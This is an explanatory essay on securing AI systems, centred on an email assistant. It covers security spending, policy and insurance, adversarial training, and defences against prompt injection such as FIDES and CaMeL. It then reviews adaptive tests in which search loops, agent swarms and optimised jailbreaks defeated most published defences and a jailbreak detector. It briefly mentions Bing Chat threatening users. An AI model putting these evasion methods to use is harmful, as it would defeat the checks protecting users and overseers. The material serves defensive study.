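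The comparison is limited because these companies had unusually strong reasons to act early. A biological attack could be catastrophic, and people would blame the developer whose model had contributed to it. Most of the companies' commitments are also voluntary, and a company can change its own thresholds when they become inconvenient.

### What a required minimum might do

Governments could also make companies spend. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated this with 5,000 companies, 200 insurers and 50 gangs that use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). They based the companies' wealth on the world's 1,000 largest firms, and took the size of ransoms and the effectiveness of security from industry data. A company that spends the typical 1% of its resources on security stops 28% of attacks.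 Spending more stops more attacks, but each further increase helps less than the one before.

In each round, a company estimates its risk from the share of companies that paid ransoms in the previous round. It then spends on security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever has the lowest expected cost. The gangs attack when they expect a profit and can afford the attempt.

When companies were free to choose, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Most of the time they did nothing, and average security soon fell almost to zero. The gangs took easy money from weak companies, which later allowed them to attack strong ones.

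A required minimum of 1% slowed the gangs down without stopping them, and the companies spent most of their wealth on security. With a 2% minimum, the average company could stop over 70% of attacks by about the tenth round. The gangs could not yet afford to attack such well-defended companies, so the attacks stopped. The companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than under the 1% minimum. Higher minimums also stopped the attacks but wasted money.

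Hastings and Sethumadhavan describe their companies as playing perfectly, but these companies only minimise their expected loss in the coming round. They don't consider that a ransom paid today will fund later attacks. Better foresight might not change much, though, because one company among 5,000 has little effect on the gangs' income and would have a reason to let the others bankrupt the gangs.

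In the simulation, insurance made little difference. When every company had to buy it, the companies still lost everything, and the insurers ended up about 10% richer. When insurers sold cover without profit, more companies bought it, but mostly companies that would otherwise have done nothing, so average security did not improve. Insurance spreads the cost of ransoms among companies, but the gangs still receive the money. The insurers charged less to companies with better security, but the simulation left out exclusions, such as refusing to pay a customer that lacks a particular defence. Insurance with strict conditions might therefore do more good than these results suggest.

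The 2% figure is not a sensible target for a real law. The simulation treats all security spending as one quantity, and in most versions companies earn nothing, so their wealth can only shrink. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let companies' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, it outgrew their losses even though their security fell to zero. They emphasise the shape of the results rather than the exact values.

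Applying the results to the email assistant also means assuming that thieves pay for new attacks with money from earlier thefts. A government-backed thief doesn't need that money, and one who already earns enough from stolen passwords can afford to experiment. A minimum might still deter such thieves by making the attack unprofitable, but it would not bankrupt them.

### The evidence dilemma

A law written before the first attacks may require the wrong defence. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The previous edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described two partial solutions: rules that take effect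 only when new evidence of a risk appears, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

The email assistant shows how an early law could go wrong. Suppose a government had required every such assistant to block messages containing known malicious phrases. Companies would have bought filters, auditors would have checked them, and thieves would have avoided those phrases. The law might then have kept companies paying for the filters, leaving them less money to restrict what the assistant can do. Even a better rule, requiring an employee to approve every outgoing message, would not have stopped the image trick used on Copilot.

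*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses several people who want stronger evidence before governments act. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence without past data. A group of 17 researchers argues that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it.

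Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence available to governments is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many receive money from the companies that governments might regulate. A good record can also mislead. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

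They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who benefits from delay, but it does not show that the calls are wrong. A company that sells filters would benefit from a law requiring them, so its claims need checking too.

Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them assess risks, keep records or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, such as registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus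 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for reporting by leading developers that would help researchers study shared risks.

One objection is that these duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to take many of these steps. That is convincing for those companies, but an annual independent assessment would be a much heavier cost for a firm of 40 people. Another objection is that the information may lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

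Their distinction resolves much of the dilemma, but not all. Process rules can also become outdated, for example if a law requires testing with a fixed list of attacks that thieves no longer use. For a catastrophic attack, better reporting may produce the decisive evidence too late. Governments would then have to decide on substantive rules while the evidence was still poor.

### Audits, reports, liability and insurance

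An audit mainly helps people who can't see a defence for themselves. The firm's partner would be more willing to pay if it knew the firm had paid too, and an auditor's finding gives the head of security something to show the finance director. But an audit does not make the firm responsible for its clients' losses, and it can falsely reassure people. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

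Incident reports mostly help other potential victims, while the company that reports bears the embarrassment, so companies will usually report too little if reporting is voluntary. The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses part of the problem, but only after an attack. A duty to report serious failures in testing would provide evidence earlier.

Legal requirements for audits and reports have developed unevenly. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU, which had passed its AI Act in 2024, had enacted a duty to report AI incidents. China, the EU and South Korea had partial requirements for independent risk assessments, and no jurisdiction had full requirements. Enacted duties also don't take effect immediately. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to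 December 2027 and August 2028.

Liability deals most directly with losses that fall on others. If the firm had to compensate its clients in full, it would have to count their $3 million loss as its own, and its best budget would rise from $41,400 to $123,600 without any official choosing a defence for it. This works only if clients can prove where the leak came from and the firm can afford to pay. A firm with $3 million in reserves can't cover $5 million of losses, so its clients would still bear part of the risk.

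Liability can also discourage people from recording what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe design flaws in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use those emails in court. A head of security who writes that the assistant is easy to fool may get the money for a defence, but if the firm refuses to pay, she has created evidence against it. Casper and colleagues therefore want to make documentation compulsory and let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions allowed this in 2025.

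Insurers could charge companies a yearly premium for the risk of a future attack, and charge less to those with better defences. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI liability insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums that depend on specific safety practices once insurers have well-organised information about the risks. A discount of $15,000 for keeping better logs, for example, would give a finance director a visible return on a defence even in a year without attacks. But an insurer would have no past attacks to count either, so it would have to base the discount on judgement or test results.

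One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggested that AI developers set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Members would police one another, set minimum standards and collaborate on safety research. A mutual would give each member a reason to care about the others' weaknesses. It would be riskier for the 26 companies that use the same email assistant, because one working attack could hit them all in the same week. At $2 million each, the claims would come to $52 million.

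The firm's clients could also pay for part of the defence. Raising the budget from $41,400 to $123,600 would lower the clients' expected losses by about $78,000 and the firm's by about $52,000. If the clients contributed $40,000 of the extra $82,200, each side would save more than it spent. A single large client could negotiate such a contribution in its next contract, but if the $3 million is spread across 40 clients, each has a reason to let the other 39 pay.

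## Choosing defences that do not depend on predicting the attack

Suppose the firm and its clients have agreed to spend $123,600 on protecting the email assistant (the firm's figures are still illustrative). The head of security could buy a filter for malicious emails, restrict what the assistant can do once an email has fooled it, or improve controls that have nothing to do with the model, such as who can open the contracts folder. All of these involve a guess about the thief, but some need a much more detailed guess than others. The firm has to know roughly what the thief's email will look like to choose a filter, but it only has to guess that the thief will get the data out by having the assistant write to her to choose a ban on writing to strangers.

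### Training against an assumed attack

Filters and training both start from examples of attacks. For image classifiers the standard method is adversarial training, which makes the guess about the attacker explicit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe it as a minimisation over a maximisation. The developer looks for the model f that achieves

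min over f of Σᵢ [ max over r in S of L(f(xᵢ + r), yᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label, r is a change to the image, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximisation stands for the attacker, who searches S, the set of allowed changes, for the one that does the most damage. The outer minimisation adjusts the model to do as well as possible on the damaged images.

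S is the developer's guess at which changes an attacker will make. It might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount, or every small rotation. Training against the changes in S does not guarantee robustness to changes outside it, and Tramèr and Boneh show that it can make the model more vulnerable to them.

Their proof uses a classifier that chooses between two labels, +1 and −1. Suppose, for illustration, that it has one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Each weak clue is shifted towards the right label by only 0.02 on average, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1, but a classifier that adds up all 10,000 is right about 97.7% of the time.

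An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.04 reverses the lean of the weak ones, and the classifier that relies on them is then right only 2.3% of the time. A classifier that uses the strong clue is barely affected by such a small shift. But an attacker who can change a single clue by 2 can flip the strong one, while changing one weak clue by that much barely affects the sum of the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do well against both attackers in this setting. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

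Results on real images are less extreme. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, models trained against several kinds of change usually had 5–10% more error than models trained against each kind alone. One digit model trained against three kinds of noise seemed to resist all of them, but it got only 52% of images right when the researchers used attacks that did not rely on its gradients. Some of the published accuracies may also be too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, which might have found more errors.

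A defender who correctly lists the kinds of change an attacker might make can still fail against a combination of them. Tramèr and Boneh found that combining a little noise with a small rotation could reduce a model's accuracy more than either alone.

### Does the training carry over to new attacks?

Developers of language models have no well-defined set S to search. They collect jailbreaks and injections, train the model to resist them, and hope that it will also resist the ones they didn't collect. There is little recent evidence on how well this works. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench, a published benchmark of attacks. They became more robust but remained well behind the newest models. The study attributes the newer models' advantage mainly to better data, several stages of safety training and red-teaming. Broad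 training may therefore generalise better than training on one benchmark, although old and new models also differ in many other ways. *SoK* also lists incomplete coverage of attacks during safety training as a possible reason why weaknesses remain.

The record for prompt injection is worse. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to ignore instructions in the text it is processing. The original evaluations of both found attack success rates close to zero. When other researchers adapted their attacks to the defences, the rates rose to 80–100% against StruQ and 46–88% against SecAlign, depending on the test. Most of a group of twelve published defences later failed against adaptive attacks too. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that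 adaptive attacks can get past defences tuned to fixed templates.

A defence that stops most single attempts can still fail when the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in tests of indirect prompt injection against coding agents. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have worked over 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts. But the thief in the firm's threat model needs only one successful email and can send any number.

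Training the model to resist attacks is still worthwhile, because a thief who needs a hundred emails to succeed has to do more work and gives the firm a hundred chances to notice her. But the model's resistance should not be the mailbox's only protection.

### Assuming that the model will be fooled

Programmers faced a similar problem in the 2000s with SQL injection. An attacker would type database commands into a form field, such as the one for a customer's name, and the database would run them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could treat that text only as data. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, the solution did not come from getting better at recognising malicious text. Nobody has found a reliable equivalent inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands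 from everything else. The alternative is to put the separation outside the model, in a conventional program that controls which actions the model may take.

OWASP's 2026 advice to assume that attackers will eventually fool the model is based on the same idea. According to Coker, OWASP wants designers to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP's more detailed advice on excessive agency is to give the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. The firm's assistant might be able to draft replies but not delete mail, and to read this month's messages but not the archive. Limiting where output may go would have helped against the image trick used on Copilot.

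*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes the developer Simon Willison's rule of thumb for which permissions to worry about, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An email assistant has all three almost by definition. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have no more than two of them in any session that doesn't require human approval.

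Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who spoke at the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2026, thinks both rules help reduce damage but are not complete defences, because researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three. An assistant that can't send anything out can still follow an emailed instruction to delete the archive.

### How FIDES keeps untrusted text away from actions

Cutting an assistant's permissions also takes those abilities away from honest requests. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is meant to be more selective. It attaches two labels to every piece of data the assistant handles. One records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the other lists who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and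 only people who may read both may read the result.

The assistant may take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. A conventional program checks both rules before each action, so persuasive wording has no effect on the check.

By themselves these rules would nearly paralyse an email assistant, because most requests begin with reading somebody else's email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner, the language model that chooses the actions. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to her manager:

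1. The planner fetches the emails. FIDES stores their text under a name, such as "emails-0", and shows the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise "emails-0". FIDES stores the summary under another name.
3. The planner orders the assistant to send the stored summary to the manager, and FIDES inserts the text as the message goes out.

A malicious instruction in one of the emails reaches only the second model, which cannot send anything. The instruction might spoil the summary, for example by making it blank, but it can't add a recipient.

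Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and a policy can then let the planner act on the answer. The attacker may still be able to cause a false yes, but she can't pass her own instructions to the planner through a one-word answer.

Costa and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can guarantee "explicit secrecy", which means that if the labels are right, confidential data cannot flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, however badly the model behaves. The guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the assistant's actions. If the assistant cancels a public event only when the mailbox contains a takeover offer, anyone who sees the cancellation learns something about the mailbox. To prevent that, the designers would have to forbid almost every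 publicly visible action once the assistant had read anything secret, which they thought too restrictive.

### The usefulness it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with its rules on.

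AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. They rejected results of this kind for several reasons, including that the policy allowed the action, such as posting a harmless message in the chat program Slack. The reported zero successes therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker might still have got the assistant to do something its user didn't want.

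The rules also stopped honest work. The researchers measured the share of ordinary tasks that each version completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

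Averaged over the four settings, completion falls from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, which is hard to accept given these figures. Their claim is more plausible for a stronger model. GPT-4o often confused the names of stored texts, and replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

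Many of the other failures were by design. Several banking tasks asked the assistant to read a file and do what it said, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES treats every decision the planner makes after reading the file as untrusted, so it blocks the payment. A better model won't help, because FIDES is designed to stop the assistant from obeying instructions in a document.

The loss therefore depends on what the firm uses its assistant for. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks required the assistant to choose its actions based on what it had read, but only 5% of the office tasks did. FIDES would take little away from an assistant that mostly summarises and forwards mail, but it would make an assistant much less useful if its main job is to carry out orders that customers send by email.

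### What a damage-limiting design still has to guess

FIDES doesn't require anyone to guess how a malicious email will be worded, but someone has to decide which data is untrusted. For the test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real firm doesn't know in advance where attacks will come in. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if someone forgets to label it. If the firm labels emails but overlooks calendar invitations, the thief can send an invitation. The labels also fail if an employee pastes part of a malicious email into her own request, since the system treats what she types as trusted.

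CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a similar design with similar limits. One model writes a plan as a short program, using only the user's request, and a separate model without tools processes the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before each tool use. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended assistant, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It processed about 2.8 times as much input text as the undefended assistant and produced about 2.7 times as much output, which makes it more expensive to run. A company also has to rebuild its assistant to use it. Debenedetti and colleagues also demonstrated ways information could leak indirectly.

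The tests that found a 7-point loss for CaMeL and a 34-point loss for FIDES used different models (o3 for CaMeL), so they don't show which design causes the smaller loss.

Both results also come from a fixed list of attacks written before the defences existed. Narisetty and colleagues, at the company LaunchSafe, ran a harder test on Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions. On a small open model, Progent cut the average success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that the researchers wrote with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They present this as one small result on a weak model, with a single handwritten attack. It is encouraging, because an attacker who knows the permissions must still find a harmful action that they allow, but it is far from proof.

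### Controls that have nothing to do with the model

A company may not need to change its AI system. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, which attackers cannot easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as training a standard model, and robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

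They use a simple model to show when that loss is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one does as well on attacks as on everything else. If all errors cost the same, the ordinary model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. These are equal when

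z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the cost of training it. If the attacks never come, any loss of accuracy is a waste.

The result changes completely if an attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If it does k times as much, the break-even loss becomes k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p). When k is 100, the break-even loss is about 47.7 points, so a robust model that was right less than half the time would still be worth having. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudulent borrower moves a loan abroad. Their recommendation therefore relies less on the formula than on their judgement that attacks are rare and that companies have cheaper ways to stop them.

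Some of these cheaper defences are ordinary. A company can require a credit card before anyone may query its model, add rules written by people, or retrain every quarter so that an attack built for the old model stops working. It can digitally sign each item of training data, so that the signature no longer matches if someone tampers with the item. It can also use several independent checks. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Raff and colleagues describe how researchers copied and then evaded a spam filter made by the company Proofpoint, while other parts of the detection system kept working. Their source for this is Proofpoint's own response, so it deserves some caution.

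The argument's weakness is that it depends on such controls existing, so a company that leaves its model weak because it expects other controls to catch the thief needs to check that it has them. The preprint also discusses a $77 million fraud against a tax authority in China, in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check and then submitted false invoices. Raff and colleagues say that registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been safer. They are surely right, but the tax authority had not done this.

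Existing controls must also cover the new use. The firm's software may raise an alarm when an employee sends 500 documents to a private address, but not when an assistant puts the same documents into web addresses. Fogel gives worse examples. In some attacks, lists of approved commands made the attacker's job easier because the agent already had permission for everything she needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to contain it.

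The advice from Raff and colleagues may not hold forever. They warn in the preprint that if a company strengthens only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans, and governments, banks and businesses that supply models to others to address it sooner. Most of their cases concern classifiers, so the break-even formula is of little use for an assistant that can send messages and open files, but their list of controls is easier to apply to one.

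### Choosing for the email assistant

The firm's main options compare as follows:

| Defence | What it stops | What it assumes | Cost in usefulness | Value if the attack never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for malicious emails | Copies of known attacks | The thief's email resembles earlier ones | Low, apart from genuine mail it blocks | Almost none |
| Model trained on collected attacks | Most crude attempts | New attacks resemble the training examples | Usually low, with some needless refusals | Little |
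| Fewer tools and less mail to read | Large thefts, however the thief words her email | The firm knows what access staff can do without | Staff search the archive themselves | High, because it also limits the assistant's mistakes |
| Separating untrusted text from actions | Emails that choose an action or a recipient | The labels are right and cover every route | High if the assistant must act on what emails say | Some, because it blocks accidental disclosures |
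| Staff approval of messages to strangers | Theft by outgoing message | Staff read what they approve | Delay, and $150,000 a year | Some, because staff catch misdirected mail |
| Separate login for the contracts folder | Theft of contracts, even by a fooled assistant | The assistant never holds the login | The assistant can't help with contracts | High, because it also hinders password thieves |

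The last column matters to a finance director who doubts that the attack will ever happen. Costa and colleagues point out that language models misread requests and take unnecessary actions even when nobody is attacking, and the results can be just as bad. An assistant that can't reach the archive can't accidentally send it to the wrong client, so the firm benefits from that restriction every year even without an attack, whereas a filter for malicious emails is useful only once someone sends one.

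Reducing the assistant's access and moving the contracts are therefore the best places to start. Approving every message to a stranger would cost more than the whole $123,600, and Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of constant approval requests and can be deceived by attackers. The firm could skip approval when the assistant has read nothing from outside since the employee made her request, because no malicious email can then have shaped its reply. If this is true of half the messages to strangers, checking only the other half would cost about $75,000, give almost the same protection and leave staff with fewer messages to read carefully.

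That leaves $48,600 for the changes to access and for closing the route that approval does not cover. The firm should stop the assistant's output from loading images or anything else from outside addresses, though staff would lose a few pictures. If any money is left, the firm can buy the filter.

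## Testing a defence against attackers who do not yet exist

Suppose a salesman tells the firm that his filter caught 990 of 1,000 malicious emails in a trial. That figure is useful for ordinary spam, because next month's spam will mostly look like last month's. But the thief in the firm's threat model can buy the same filter, try emails on it until one gets through, and send the firm only that one. The people who wrote the 1,000 emails had never seen the filter, so the trial shows little about how it would do against her.

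### The worst case

Let s(a, D) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence D. The salesman's trial estimates the average of s over a fixed sample of attacks, which is how developers normally score a classifier. A defence's robustness depends instead on

max over a in A of s(a, D)

where A is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, such as every email an outsider could send. If ten of the 1,000 emails always get through and the other 990 never do, the average is 1% but the worst case is 100%.

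The order of events matters as well. Suppose there are only two malicious emails and two filters, and each filter stops one of the emails. If the thief has to write her email before the firm chooses a filter, the firm picks the one that stops it and she always fails. If the firm installs its filter first, she sends the other email and always succeeds. In general,

max over a of [min over D of s(a, D)] ≤ min over D of [max over a of s(a, D)]

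so an attacker never does worse by choosing last. A static test, which runs a fixed list of known attacks, lets the defender choose last, because the designer could read the list before building the defence. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the finished defence and then designs attacks to beat it.

No tester can try every attack in A, and the best attack a tester finds can't be more successful than the best one in A. Apart from sampling error, a test therefore gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If the tester finds an email that works 80% of the time, the worst-case success rate is at least about 80%, but if the tester finds no attack that works, it could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

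### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and showed that static and adaptive tests can give very different results. For most of these defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with fixed lists of attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

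All the new attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising versions and changes them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods, which calculate the most effective changes, are still unreliable for language models, and the researchers used one against only a single defence.
- For reinforcement learning, they trained a language model to attack, rewarding it for text that came closer to working. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each target.
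- In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, with a limit of 800 queries (tries against the defended system) for each target.
- For human red-teaming, they held an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

They chose whichever methods seemed most likely to work against each defence. The success rates below are shares of attack goals that the automated methods eventually reached, not shares of attempts that worked:

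| Kind of defence | Number tested | How it works | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 | Extra text reminds the model what to trust or refuse | 95% or more against all three |
| Training | 3 | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% against one, 100% against two |
| Filtering | 4 | A separate model looks for attacks | 90% or more against three, 71% against one |
| Secret check | 2 | A hidden test shows whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | 95% against one, all against the other |

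The contrast is clearest for two of the prompting defences. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed attack from the AgentDojo benchmark achieved as few as 1% of its goals against them, while the search method achieved over 95%.

These figures vary with the model behind the defence. The 1% came from a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. When the researchers put the same marking defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time, so even a static test would have raised doubts. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant. The search method succeeded 75% of the time against that model with no added defence, and between 47% and 81% of the time with one, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise those numbers. They may be right,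 but within 800 queries the marking defence lowered the rate from 75% to 47%, so it helped on at least one model.

They also left out designs such as CaMeL, because in most of their scenarios an attack cannot succeed if the assistant fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on filters and training, but no evidence against separating untrusted text from actions.

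The contest participants collectively beat all 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the program beat 69% of them. Much of this advantage probably came from the number of participants, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the program ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

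### Adaptive tests in 2026

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. They built 360 attack pages based on ten real websites. Each page has an ordinary-looking pop-up with a button that leads to a malicious download, a fake login form or a request for permission. A screenshot of the page doesn't show where the button leads. A language model with information about how the defence worked then used the defence's responses to revise the pop-ups and their backgrounds, with at most ten tries per page.

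With the revised pages, agents completed the harmful action about 92% of the time on average, whether they saw only screenshots or also read a list of the page's buttons and links. Adaptation accounts for only a small part of this, because the original pages already worked about 78% of the time on screenshot-only agents and 81% on the others. Most of the defences barely reduced the original pages' success. Several of the same defences had cut success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly, so changing the style of attack was enough to defeat them, even without adaptation.

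Adapting the attacks greatly weakened the few defences that had stopped many of the original pages. When one detector that examines screenshots was protecting agents that read the list of buttons and links, the original pages succeeded 15.9% of the time and the revised pages succeeded 80.6% of the time. The detector had stopped the original pages largely by accident, because nearly all of its alarms came from a check on visual complexity, which plain borders around the screenshots had set off.

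A defence's own designers can run adaptive tests too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. Their attacker knows everything about the model and the detector, and searches for the text that minimises

(1 − λ) × J + λ × E

where J is low when the model is likely to comply, E is low when the detector's alarm signal is weak, and λ sets the balance between the two. Against one existing detector, the attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection 78% of the time on one model and 90% on another. The researchers' own detector still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on the second model. That is a much better result, but they designed the attack as well as the detector, and someone who wanted the detector to fail might have found a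 better attack. Both models also date from 2023.

### What passing each kind of test supports

A static test, which runs a fixed list of attacks against a defence, takes little effort, and a failure reveals a weakness. Passing is evidence only that the defence stops the attacks on the list and close copies of them. A firm can still usefully rerun the list after every update to check that an old weakness hasn't returned.

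A tester can also hold out some types of attack, so that the designers can't prepare for them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) did this for image classifiers. It introduced four new attacks and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks they hadn't been trained on. The firm could do something similar by developing a filter with emails and testing it with calendar invitations.

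Passing a test on held-out attacks is evidence that a defence generalises beyond the attacks its designers had in mind. However, testers can hold out only attacks that someone has already thought of, and a handful of types is a very small sample. If a defence resists all four held-out types, the 95% upper bound on the share of future types that would beat it is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, even if those four were a random sample of future types. The test also loses its value once designers train on the held-out attacks.

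A defence passes an automated search when a particular program fails to find an attack within its budget, but that program may be weak. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that most researchers don't release their attack programs, for fear of misuse. The only adaptive attacker that anyone could rerun from published code had very little success, even against older models.

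Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker. It runs teams of AI agents that propose prompt injections, see one another's best attempts and leave notes on a shared board. It reliably got models to follow hidden instructions, even models that had seemed nearly immune. Attacks from an earlier public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks were not adapted to the new models, so the low rate is weaker evidence of resistance than results from a fresh contest would be. Every model tested was much less resistant to more capable attacking agents. A passing result against last year's attacker may therefore be out of date, even if the defence has not changed.

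In each of the researchers' 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model do something unrelated to the user's request and not necessarily harmful, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutor. This tests whether a model obeys strangers, without giving it credit for refusing an obviously malicious order. But it does not test theft directly, so the models might have refused to send an attacker the contents of a mailbox. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google normally puts around Gemini.

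When a defence passes a human red-team exercise, it means that certain people failed to break it with the time and information they had. The best tester matters more than the average one, because a defence's average result can badly understate the worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 contest in which entrants tried to get 50 malicious programs past several detectors. The winning defence stopped 77% of the programs submitted against it, and its designers had prepared for attackers who probe it repeatedly. But the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

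A public bounty brings in more people than a hired red team and keeps running after the team has left. If nobody claims the reward, either nobody has found an attack or whoever found one had a better use for it. In the earlier example, a careful thief might value a flaw in a widely used assistant at $160,000, so a $5,000 reward would hardly tempt her. The firm should also check how many people tried, because a bounty that attracts only three people is a weak test.

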